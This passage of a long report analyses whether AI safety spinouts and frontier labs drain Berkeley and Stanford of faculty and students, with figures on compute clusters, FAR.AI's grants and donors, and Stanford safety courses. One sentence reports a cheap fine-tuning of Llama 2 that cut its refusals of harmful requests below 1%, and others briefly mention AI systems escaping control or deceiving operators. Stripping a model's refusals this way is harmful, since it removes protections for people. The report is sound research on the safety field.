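| Dragan kept half her time for Berkeley | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |

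The labs take more faculty time than the spinouts under most of these assumptions, but by much less than the five-to-zero count suggests, and in the last row the spinouts take more. The third row probably overstates the time lost to spinouts. Universities allow professors those 39 days whether they spend them on a safety company or on consulting for a bank, and a board member such as Song is unlikely to have used them all. If Steinhardt has exceeded 40%, however, the spinouts' total should be higher.

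The result depends heavily on Dragan because so few safety professors have moved. One more senior departure could double the count in either column. The labs also pose a greater future risk than spinouts, because a full-time lab job can become permanent, as Levinstein's did, while a founder who works within the university's limits stays on the faculty.

### Whether spinouts keep people out of the labs

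A spinout can help a university if its founder would otherwise have gone to a lab. Suppose the spinout takes a share *s* of a professor's time, and without it the professor would have left for a lab full-time with probability *q*. The university loses *s* of the professor's time with the spinout and an expected *q* without it, so it keeps more of that time on average with the spinout if *q* is greater than *s*.

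A founder who spends a day a week on the spinout has an *s* of 0.2. If that professor would otherwise have had a one in four chance of going to a lab, the university would gain 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 of a professor. If the founder spent 40% of their time on the spinout instead, the university would lose 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 of a professor. Steinhardt's own chance of returning to a lab is hard to estimate, though it should be higher now than when he left OpenAI because the labs offer so much pay and compute. Any professor who has recently turned down a lab's offer has a *q* well above zero.

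This calculation treats founding a spinout as an alternative to joining a lab, but Virtue AI may have made a lab job more likely by bringing together several founders whom Meta could hire as a group. The pattern is older than AI safety. Akcigit and colleagues begin with Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2013 sold Google a start-up that grew out of his Toronto laboratory and joined the company with two of his graduate students. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but a lab can still hire its staff, as Google DeepMind hired Emmons after he had helped lead FAR.AI.

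Some researchers turn down lab jobs without needing a spinout as an alternative. Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of Texas explain their decision in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026). They worry that expertise is gathering inside a few companies, while society needs people outside them who understand AI well enough to govern it. They acknowledge that the labs' researchers use models months ahead of public ones, an advantage professors on campus usually lack.

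Spinouts that test the labs' models, as Transluce does, can provide some of that access without a lab job. They may be the only realistic alternative for researchers who want to study the newest systems but publish independently. People do sometimes leave labs for these spinouts, as Chowdhury left OpenAI for Transluce, but one move isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

The effect is probably larger for graduates than for professors. If the five CHAI graduates now at safety nonprofits had joined frontier labs, the labs would employ 11 of the 16 (69%) instead of six (38%). The universities would have the same number of professors, but five more people would work at companies that decide what they can publish.

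## Compute on campus and the Center for AI Safety's cluster

Some researchers may leave universities because their experiments need more compute than they can get there. Compute, the processors and processor time needed to train and test AI models, comes mostly from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) reports that in 2024 an A100, the GPU that academic papers mention most, cost about $19,000 and its successor, the H100, about $30,000. In its summary of the study by Akcigit and colleagues, the Becker Friedman Institute argues that fixed costs like these have moved the advantage in AI research away from universities.

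Closing the spinouts would not bring back a safety researcher who left campus for lack of compute, because she would still need the hardware and would probably look for it at a frontier lab. A compute shortage therefore lowers *p*, the chance that a spinout's recruit would otherwise have been a professor. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because lab pay and hardware costs rose over the same years. Some people also want things that campus hardware can't provide, such as the unreleased models that Dragan could study at Google DeepMind.

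### What academic groups can use

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, most of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. 85% had no budget for renting GPUs from cloud companies, and 66% rated their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two or three days for GPUs. The respondents volunteered through social media and academic chat groups, so people with complaints may be overrepresented, and dissatisfaction with a cluster does not show that a researcher would resign over it.

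Published papers give similar numbers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of four GPUs per accepted paper on large general-purpose models between 2022 and 2024. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examines papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a count, 36% used one or two GPUs, 52% used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more. These counts are probably low. Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors about 140 papers and found that 46% had used more GPUs than the paper listed, while 15% had used fewer.

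The median paper in Chen and colleagues' data had GPU hardware about 14 times as fast in 2025 as in 2020, roughly the speed of four A100s. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in five years, so the gap would have widened roughly 300-fold. The first figure measures the speed of a machine and the second the total work in a training run, but no plausible correction for that difference would close a gap that size.

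### Campus and national clusters

Stanford's main shared machine for AI is Marlowe, a cluster of 248 H100 GPUs managed by the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and open to all seven of the university's schools, according to HAI's *About Marlowe*. New faculty users get 5,000 free GPU-hours. After that, a medium-sized project can use up to 10,000 GPU-hours in a cycle of about 12 weeks, enough to run about five GPUs nonstop. That would cost $3,000 at $0.30 per GPU-hour, the rate since September 2026 according to HAI's *Apply for access to Marlowe*.

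A few groups get far more GPUs than most. In 2026 Dan Yamins's team reserved 192 of Marlowe's 248 to train a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The cluster is crowded for most groups. By 24 November more than 200 research groups had used it, according to Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates*, so equal shares would be little more than one GPU each. Researchers used 3 million GPU-hours in the first 22 months, about three-quarters of what the cluster could supply running continuously.

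Berkeley's resources are harder to measure. Its researchers share Savio, which Berkeley Lab's *Scientific Computing Group* describes as an institutional and condo cluster, meaning that research groups can add machines they buy to the shared system. One part of it, at NASA's Ames Research Center, has 32 GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UC Berkeley signs supercomputer hosting agreement with NASA Ames Research Center*. Undated notes by the GitHub user chawins, in *savio-note*, show that the group of David Wagner, a Berkeley security researcher, could use a set of 1080 Ti GPUs, a consumer model from 2017. Neither source is a current inventory, and some Berkeley groups surely own better machines. Educators quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) complained that researchers used most of their universities' clusters, leaving students to compete for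 time.

The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* lists 1,144 GPUs at Harvard after an expansion in 2026, more than four times Marlowe's count. A shortage at Berkeley or Stanford therefore depends partly on what the university and its donors choose to pay for.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared resource for AI research, as a pilot in January 2024. Its private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. It was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF is making it permanent. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead. The money covers operations and coordination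 but no new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals.

National computing systems may help Berkeley and Stanford more than most universities. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities, a group that includes both, made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared computing systems from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

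The National Research Platform, which pools machines from many campuses, had 1,465 GPUs in 2025, according to Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses*. An average of 800 were in use each day, leaving more than 600 free. This weakens the argument that a simple shortage of processors is to blame for departures. But idle GPUs scattered across campuses are little use for a job that needs 64 of them linked by a fast network, and some researchers may not know that they can ask for them.

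### One model on academic hardware

Whether four GPUs are enough depends on the job. In the common 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory to run, and one with 70 billion needs about 140. The larger A100 has 80 gigabytes. Each of the eight H100s in a Marlowe machine also has 80, according to Stanford Data Science.

| Job | Four A100s (typical researcher) | Eight H100s (one Marlowe machine) |
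|---|---|---|
| Run an open model with 7 billion parameters | Needs one GPU | Needs one GPU |
| Run an open model with 70 billion parameters | Needs two GPUs | Needs two GPUs |
| Run an open model with 400 billion parameters | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Train a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch | 170 days | 32 days |

A typical academic can therefore test open models large enough to be interesting. A model with 400 billion parameters fits only if the researcher stores the parameters less precisely, which can reduce its accuracy, or links several machines, which 41% of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents could not do.

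Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further to change its behaviour, is often cheap too. Pranav Gade and three colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on a budget of a few hundred dollars until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*.

Training from scratch is much harder. The last row of the table gives Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates for Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023. A group with four GPUs for a few days couldn't complete a 170-day job. A Stanford group could train the model in 32 days on eight H100s. That is 6,144 GPU-hours, which fits within a medium-sized Marlowe project and would cost about $1,840. A Berkeley group without its own machines would have to apply for national computing time or find a sponsor.

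### Which safety work needs large compute

Theoretical work needs almost no compute. A university group developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game, and Michael Cohen's conditions for an AI system escaping control are mathematical.

Testing open models takes a few GPUs. About half of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied examined how finished models behave in use, and only 13% dealt with training from scratch. The papers most often used Meta's openly available Llama models. In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave called capable open models a big benefit to academics and nonprofits, noting that they trailed the best closed models but easily beat the leading models of a year or two before. Models at that level are good enough for many safety questions, but a researcher who wants to know whether the newest systems deceive their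 operators has to test those systems.

Researchers can also study closed models through their public interfaces, which doesn't require a cluster. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that works by asking a model a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions and looking for a pattern in the answers. Most of the cost of this kind of work is the fee for each query. These fees can add up, and one class in the 2025 education report used its whole allowance in a weekend.

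Controlled training experiments sit in between. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision, where researchers credited the success of a model called CLIP to its training objective, and it took three years for more careful experiments to show that the objective deserved less credit. Universities are good places for that kind of checking. A safety group that wanted to learn whether removing dangerous texts from the training data makes a model safer, for example, would have to train several models that differ only in their data.

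Some work does belong at a lab. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and became its chief scientist. At the time, he believed that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls this a bad take and says he now sees "way more scope for independent research". He still thinks companies are the easiest place for full-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for research that requires complete access to the insides of the most capable models. But he thinks the labs' safety teams stick to a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that outside organizations could try others.

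Irving is about to start a nonprofit, so he has a stake in the case for independent research. His experience also comes from AISI, which has tested models such as Anthropic's Mythos and has closer ties to the labs than a university department does. Still, he knows both settings well, and he changed his mind after seeing the second. If he is right, a lack of compute forces fewer safety researchers off campus than many of them believe, which weakens the defense that a spinout's recruits could not have done the work at a university.

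Even with a thousand GPUs, a professor couldn't see inside the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google or repeat their training. The three companies no longer disclose how much compute or data they use to train their models, according to a 2026 Stanford report cited by The Information. Researchers who need access can get it only through a job at a lab or an agreement with one, and some spinouts have such agreements.

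### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's nonprofit, set up a cluster of 256 A100s for outside researchers to use for free. It has 32 machines with eight GPUs each on Oracle's cloud, according to the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Marlowe has 248 GPUs, but they are newer H100s. By Khandelwal and colleagues' timings for Pythia-6.9B, they are about as fast as 600 A100s.

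By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used the cluster and produced 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). The center has not published a count of users by university. Its page gives the affiliations of 16 professors it supports, two at Berkeley and two at Stanford. If the same share of all users were at the two universities, that would be about 88 people, though professors on a publicity page are a poor sample of users.

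The page lists 52 projects with named authors, and at least 15 (29%) include a Berkeley or Stanford professor. Wagner, whose group had those old consumer GPUs, is an author on six. A 1080 Ti has 11 gigabytes of memory and can't hold even a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, so the center's A100s could make a real difference to a group like his.

The center does not publish the cluster's cost either. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving a comparable eight-GPU machine from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $130,000 a year. At that price, the 32 machines would cost about $4.2 million a year, or $54,000 for each of the 77 papers. Oracle may well have charged less. If the Berkeley and Stanford groups used 29% of the time, they received compute worth about $1.2 million a year. That is more than the $880,000 they would lose if a tenth of Transluce's donations would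 otherwise have gone to them. Both figures rest on guesses, but they suggest that campus groups can gain about as much in compute as they might lose in donations.

Access has narrowed since then. By April 2025 the center had stopped taking applications. According to its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the programme was already primarily for professors because capacity was limited. In September 2025 the center was accepting new outside users only if they held AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The cluster was still running then, but there is no clear public evidence that it still runs in late 2026.

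### Relief and dependence

The cluster is the best example so far of a spinout giving something back to Berkeley and Stanford. The Center paid for hardware that the universities did not provide, before Marlowe opened to Stanford researchers in January 2025. Professors kept their posts while using the cluster, and their students got experience with larger models than they could otherwise have run.

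It is less clear how much of the work depended on the cluster. The center says the research would otherwise have been "computationally prohibitive", but its list includes Gade's few-hundred-dollar experiment and Pacchiardi's lie detector, which a group with four GPUs could probably have managed. More hardware also seems to increase influence only modestly. Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the GPU capability ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher by citations than similar papers from the same year. For doctoral students, the main benefit may have been speed, since a student who waits three days for each experiment has fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

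Free compute did not keep everyone on campus either. Dragan, Song and Koyejo all appear as authors on the center's list, and all three later took jobs at frontier labs. Song and Koyejo worked with Bo Li on one of the papers, an award-winning assessment of how far users can trust GPT models, and the three founded Virtue AI with Guestrin the next year. They might have worked together without the cluster, but support for campus research can also help professors start companies.

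The Center for AI Safety lets researchers use its cluster only for projects it has approved in advance, and under its rules anyone who works on something else risks suspension. Work that makes models more capable in general is out of scope, even if it also makes them safer. The center bases this rule on an argument its researchers made in a 2024 paper, that most safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so much work done in the name of safety measures nothing distinct. Other safety researchers draw the line elsewhere, but a professor who disagrees with the center can't use its GPUs to gather evidence against its position.

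Time limits may matter more to students than topics do. The center grants access for one or two four-month periods and then reviews the project. A doctoral student who relied on the cluster for five years would need at least eight approvals, and would have been stuck if the 2025 restrictions had come at the wrong moment. Projects that need only a few weeks of GPU time carry much less risk.

Stanford now has less reason to depend on the center, because Marlowe is faster than the center's cluster and any Stanford professor can apply to use it, whatever the topic. Berkeley groups without their own machines have more reason to depend on the center. Their main alternative is publicly funded computing, and public funders also have priorities and deadlines. Allen and Taufer worry that professors will study whatever attracts money. The NSF award that funds ACCESS, the system through which most academics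 apply for time on national machines, ends in 2027, well before a student who started a doctorate this autumn will finish.

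## Grants, desks and joint research from nonprofits

Nonprofits can give universities more than GPUs. FAR.AI, the organization Gleave runs, makes grants to academics, provides desks for safety researchers in Berkeley, holds workshops and writes papers with professors and doctoral students. It also posts its tax returns online, according to *We are committed to transparency*, so it is the easiest spinout to use in testing whether these organizations strengthen the universities they came from. The figures below come from its 2024 return, as transcribed by Siviq, a website about nonprofits' finances.

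| Activity | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's own research | $2.96 million | 34% |
| Events and workshops | $1.96 million | 23% |
| Grants to other researchers | $1.46 million | 17% |
| Berkeley office | $1.14 million | 13% |
| Management | $1.09 million | 13% |

Events, grants and the office took 53% of the budget ($4.56 million). FAR.AI's own staff use the office and attend the events, but the organization clearly spends a lot on other people's research. These figures don't show how much of that money reaches Berkeley and Stanford.

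### Grants to academics

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to technical AI safety researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page lists four recipients, one at Berkeley and none at Stanford. Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley is trying to explain the decisions of AI systems that play games such as chess and Go better than any human. He uses weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. The other three, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich, work on finding and fixing weaknesses in AI models.

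FAR.AI does not publish the size of each grant, but its tax return shows that all $1.46 million of its 2024 grants went to Europe. ETH Zurich is the only European university among the four, so its project probably received most or all of the money. Tomlin's grant must have come later or in some other form. FAR.AI's grants totaled only $45,000 in 2023, so Berkeley can't have received much before 2025. If Tomlin's grant pays for one doctoral student for two years, it is worth about $200,000.

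FAR.AI had too few people to evaluate applications, so it considered only researchers whom established experts had nominated. Berkeley and Stanford together won one of the four grants, although such a rule should favour well-connected universities like them. FAR.AI planned to invite public applications, but its later *Programs* page, which uses the funder's new name, lists the same four grants. Either the programme had slowed down or nobody had updated the list.

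The money for these FAR.AI grants came from Open Philanthropy, which also funds researchers at Berkeley and Stanford directly. FAR.AI therefore adds something only when it picks a researcher Open Philanthropy would have missed. It may well do so, since its staff know the technical field, but a university that receives one of these grants owes most of it to Open Philanthropy.

### Desks in Berkeley

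FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in downtown Berkeley, in 2023. That December its users were FAR.AI itself, MATS, the research group AI Impacts and several independent researchers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). No university group was among them. By 2024 the office had 40 to 50 members, a weekly seminar and a residency for new organizations.

Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and FAR.AI prices longer memberships to cover the office's operating costs. When it opened the office to new members, it was running the office at cost or a slight loss and hoped that members would eventually pay for everything, according to *Announcing FAR Labs*. In 2024, the office cost between $23,000 and $29,000 per member. FAR.AI earned $429,000 from all its activities that year, so members paid at most 38% of the office's cost. Donors covered the rest. One of them, Open Philanthropy,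 gave $1.7 million over three years for the office, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that publishes many of the same grants.

A Berkeley doctoral student who visited for a month would get a free desk, lunch and dinner. She already has a desk on campus but may lack the company of other people who work on safety, especially if her adviser studies something else. The seminars could help. Recent speakers came from Apollo Research, the Alignment Research Center, Timaeus and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to *From Discovery to Deployment*. None of these organizations is a university, so she would probably hear about work that her department's seminars don't cover, and she would also meet possible employers.

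The office probably helps researchers without a university affiliation the most. It makes Berkeley a better place to do safety research, which may help the university attract students and postdocs, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Workshops and joint papers

FAR.AI spent more on events in 2024 than on grants. It held large workshops in the Bay Area and Europe and smaller sessions for researchers, companies and policymakers. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy gave it another $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. The 2026 programme included workshops in London in March and Seoul in July, with a Bay Area workshop planned for the winter.

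A student at either university can easily get to the Bay Area workshop and might find a co-author or a postdoc there, benefits that a count of grants would miss. But a student from Toronto or Seoul gains as much from the workshops as one from Stanford. Two days of talks also cannot replace the weekly criticism that Gleave considers the main reason to do a doctorate.

Joint papers are closer to supervision than grants or desks are, because students learn by writing them. FAR.AI published 12 papers in 2024 and supported outside researchers through collaboration and mentoring. Nobody appears to have published how many of its papers had Berkeley or Stanford authors, or how many of those authors were students.

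The distinction between current and former students is also hard to apply. One of FAR.AI's best-known papers showed that an opponent can reliably beat Go programs that play better than any human. Gleave and Michael Dennis wrote it with Stuart Russell and others, and were still doctoral students at Berkeley when it first appeared in 2022. Gleave and Dennis had finished by the end of 2023, so if the three wrote a paper together today, it would be a collaboration between Berkeley and two of its former students. The 2022 paper also doesn't show that FAR.AI gave Berkeley anything, since Russell's students might have written it without a spinout.

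The fairest test would count only papers on which a current student worked with FAR.AI staff who had not come from the same research group. Erik Jenner's work with Gleave would not count, because Gleave was mentoring him at CHAI. When FAR.AI launched, it was trying out a project with Steinhardt's laboratory that might have counted.

The Alignment Research Center and METR have fewer documented ties of this kind with universities. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave one of the seminars at FAR.AI's office, and Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, is the unpaid secretary of FAR.AI's board, but these ties connect spinouts to each other. Chan's move from Berkeley to METR does link a spinout to a university, but it took him away from campus.

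The Alignment Research Center could easily take on a visiting doctoral student, because its theoretical work suits a thesis, but a student who helped METR test frontier models might have to keep confidential some of the work she needed to publish. Without a count of visitors and co-authors, neither organization is evidence for or against the claim that spinouts strengthen universities.

### Whether spinouts and campuses compete for donors

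FAR.AI's help benefits a university less if FAR.AI's donors would otherwise have given the money to the university directly. Open Philanthropy is the obvious donor to examine, because it has funded CHAI since 2016 and FAR.AI since 2022.

Open Philanthropy helped launch UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) with $5.6 million over five years, according to its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. In 2019 it added $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. In 2021 it renewed its support with almost $12 million over five years, partly to train more students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

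CHAI has also benefited from grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that has hired people and bought equipment for the center. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1.13 million to set up CHAI's own compute cluster and pay a part-time administrator, and another $705,000 partly to employ machine learning researchers. A further $1.05 million paid for interns' stipends, software and compute, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. BERI is not one of the five spinouts, but it is a better example than FAR.AI of a nonprofit that strengthens a Berkeley research group.

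At Stanford, Percy Liang has received the most grant money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $1.34 million for four years of safety research by Liang and three graduate students, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*. Open Philanthropy later gave his work $1.5 million, partly in the hope of bringing younger researchers into the field. It also paid $2.94 million for a test of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. A smaller Stanford grant supported Christopher Potts's research on interpretability, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*. Another supported alignment research by Clark Barrett and a student, according to Open Philanthropy.

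FAR.AI's grants began with $625,000 in December 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*. Besides money for its office and events, it later received $2.16 million for general support, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, and $2.4 million for research projects, according to Open Philanthropy. In September 2025 it received $28.7 million over three years to expand its research team and start a fellowship programme and a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*.

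| Recipient of Open Philanthropy's money | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, directly | 2016–2021 | $17.7 million |
| CHAI, through BERI | Various | $2.9 million |
| Other Berkeley groups | Various | $1.6 million |
| Stanford groups | 2017–2025 | $6.7 million |
| FAR.AI, for its own work | 2022–2025 | $42.2 million |
| FAR.AI, to pass on to others | 2024 | $12.0 million |

The totals are minimums because they leave out some smaller grants. The Berkeley and Stanford groups received about $28.8 million. FAR.AI received about one and a half times as much for its own work in less than three years, though some of that money is for future work. The 2025 grant to FAR.AI is worth $9.6 million a year, four times the $2.4 million a year that CHAI received from its 2021 grant.

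A gap that large makes competition plausible, but it doesn't show that the campuses lost anything. Open Philanthropy more than doubled CHAI's annual funding in 2021, before FAR.AI existed, and kept making grants to campus groups afterwards. In February 2025 it gave $775,000 to Anca Dragan's Berkeley laboratory, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Open Philanthropy still described her as the laboratory's leader a year after she joined Google DeepMind, which is modest evidence that Berkeley had not lost all of her time. CHAI's five-year grant ran out around the start of 2026. If Open Philanthropy replaced it with a much smaller one while tripling its support for spinouts, the case for competition would be much stronger.

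Open Philanthropy classified $10.5 million in grants for FAR.AI's office, events and general support as building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. It classified the other $31.7 million, for FAR.AI's own work, under risks from advanced AI, the same category as its grants to Berkeley and Stanford. If the two categories have separate budgets, only the $31.7 million could have gone to the campuses instead.

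Universities might not have been able to use all of FAR.AI's 2025 grant. Liang's 2017 grant worked out at about $111,000 per student per year. At that rate, FAR.AI's grant would support about 86 doctoral students for three years, more than five groups the size of Sanmi Koyejo's. Berkeley and Stanford do not have five spare professors of AI safety to supervise them, but they could probably find supervisors for the eight or nine students that a tenth of the grant would support.

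Open Philanthropy let FAR.AI choose grant recipients, which is another sign that money was not the main constraint. By the end of 2024 FAR.AI had paid out no more than $1.46 million of the $12 million, which it attributed to its limited capacity to evaluate researchers. A donor with more money than good proposals can fund a spinout without taking money from a campus. This could change quickly if donors' budgets shrank or they received more good proposals.

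Other donors fund both sides too. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. The funders it named included Schmidt Sciences, whose grant holders could still apply to use the Center for AI Safety's cluster in 2025. But Open Philanthropy's two large grants to FAR.AI that year total $35.3 million, so the other funders' share was probably small. Any competition with the campuses therefore depends mostly on how Open Philanthropy divides its money.

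### Whether hosts recruit their guests

A nonprofit that hosts a doctoral student has a long time to judge whether to hire her. If it hires her before she finishes, the university loses the rest of her research and the help she would have given younger students. She also has little chance of becoming a professor without the degree, so her *p* falls almost to zero. However, her supervisor has time to take on another student.

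Neither Chan nor Daniel Filan, the two people in the Berkeley count who may have left without finishing, went to FAR.AI. Filan's employer, MATS, had desks in FAR.AI's office in December 2023, but a shared office is weak evidence of recruitment.

Gleave and Scott Emmons were much more involved with a nonprofit than any visiting student would be, and both still finished their doctorates. But founders are unusually committed, and a third-year student with a failing project might respond differently to a job offer.

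FAR.AI's salaries give students less reason to leave early than frontier labs' salaries do. One of its research scientists had a base salary of about $136,000 in 2024, which is far more than a student stipend but less than half what the labs were paying for fairly junior posts in 2026.

The risk will grow as FAR.AI expands. In January 2026 it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and take at least 20 fellows a year. Some fellows may be doctoral students who return to campus with new skills, and others may stay on as staff.

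If all 15 new researchers were recent graduates with the same chance of a faculty post as CHAI's other graduates (3 in 11), universities would lose about four future professors. Of earlier graduates who became professors, 15% ended up at Berkeley or Stanford, and at that rate the two would lose about 0.6 of a professor between them. Both figures are high estimates, because they assume that no equally good candidate would fill the posts, and some of the new staff will be engineers or people already working in industry. But losing four professors would matter in a field with so few supervisors.

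## Courses, supervision and the next students

When a professor leaves, the students who lose most may be those who haven't enrolled yet. The best evidence for this is a study of start-ups, Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (*Journal of Finance*, 2024). They identified AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, then counted the AI companies that graduates of those universities later founded.

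The two economists found the professors by searching LinkedIn, partly using the names of reviewers for three leading AI conferences. Of the 211 who left, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 started their own. Berkeley lost 11, the third most after Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington, and Stanford lost eight. Seventy of the 211 (33%) kept a university affiliation, as Jacob Steinhardt did when he founded Transluce. The true total is probably higher, since a check of four universities suggested the search had found about 71% of their AI professors.

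Gofman and Jin then studied 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI companies. They compared them with 1,531 graduates of the same universities who founded other information technology companies. If a university or its city had declined, professors might have left and students might have founded fewer companies of every kind, so the decline should have affected the comparison group too.

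For each graduating class, the researchers took the share of the university's AI professors who left each year and averaged it over the previous six years. They controlled for the year, the department's ranking and lasting differences between universities. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of tenured professors leaving, or about two percentage points a year, went with about 5% fewer AI founders. In a department with ten AI professors, that rise means roughly one extra departure in six years (10 × 0.02 × 6 = 1.2). The number of other technology founders did not change measurably. The same rise at all 84 universities would correspond to a loss of about 25 of the 504 AI founders.

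The timing of departures matters most for the drain argument. Departures four to six years before a class graduated reduced the number of founders and cut their early funding by about 20%, while departures in the last three years had no measurable effect on the number of founders. Most of the affected students had therefore never met the professor, and Gofman and Jin conclude that they missed out on specialist knowledge. The effect was strongest for professors of deep learning, then the newest branch of AI, and for leading departments, which supports this conclusion. It was also clear among founders with master's degrees and doctorates, but not among those with only a bachelor's degree. If safety follows the same pattern, the departures of 2026 will affect students who graduate in about 2030 to 2032, so full classrooms today don't rule out a loss.

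The study is only indirect evidence about safety spinouts. Gofman and Jin counted companies, not theses or safety papers. They included only professors who moved into business, and their data end three years before the earliest of the five spinouts. Departures were also not random. An AI group already in decline might lose professors and produce fewer founders for the same reason, and the comparison with other technology founders would not detect that. I still expect losing a safety professor to do similar harm, because a doctoral student in safety needs an expert's knowledge at least as much as a founder does.

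Departures of untenured professors had no measurable effect, which the economists think is partly because untenured professors are less likely to supervise doctoral students. This result fits the recent cases badly, as Sanmi Koyejo, for example, was an assistant professor advising 16 doctoral students.

### Safety courses at Stanford

Stanford puts enough of its schedules online to follow some of its safety teaching over several years. CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, covers the subject most directly, and Max Lamparth created it as a postdoc. He finished his doctorate in August 2023, and three Stanford professors advised him on his research and teaching, according to Stanford's *Max Lamparth*. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) also lists him as the teacher of a spring course with the same title, probably an earlier version, and of a winter course on AI governance.

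In autumn 2024 Lamparth gave most of the CS120 lectures. Stanford (2024) lists five guest lecturers and names no outside employer for any of them. A year later the guests included two people from OpenAI, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Deb Raji of Berkeley and Daniel Johnson of Transluce (Stanford, 2025). Students who wanted to audit the course had to ask first because the classroom might fill up.

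The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (February 2026) listed CS120 as an autumn course under Lamparth, but this autumn the course site still had the 2025 schedule. The course may have lapsed, or nobody may have updated the site. Stanford already describes Lamparth's postdoctoral fellowship in the past tense. Because postdoc contracts are temporary, Stanford's main safety course depended on someone who would have to leave his post whether or not any spinout existed.

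The center lists 13 courses. The three it calls foundational are Lamparth's, Koyejo's introduction to AI, and a course on the ethics of AI taught by Carlos Guestrin. Koyejo and Guestrin helped found Virtue AI, and both were still listed as teachers well over a year later, so starting the company had not ended their teaching.

| Stanford course | Term | Teachers | Tie to a company or spinout |
|---|---|---|---|
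| Introduction to AI Safety | Autumn 2024 and 2025 | Max Lamparth | None known |
| Introduction to AI (CS221) | Spring | Sanmi Koyejo | Virtue AI, then Meta |
| Ethics of AI | Spring | Carlos Guestrin | Virtue AI |
| Interpretability | Spring 2026 | Thomas Icard, Atticus Geiger and two others | Geiger: Goodfire |
| Governing AI | Autumn | Nate Persily, Rob Reich, Anka Reuel, Sanmi Koyejo | Koyejo: as above |
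| Validation of Safety-Critical Systems | Winter | Sydney Katz | None known |
| Safe and Interactive Robotics | Winter | Dorsa Sadigh | None known |
| Seminar on AI Safety | Spring | Faculty in rotation | Varies |

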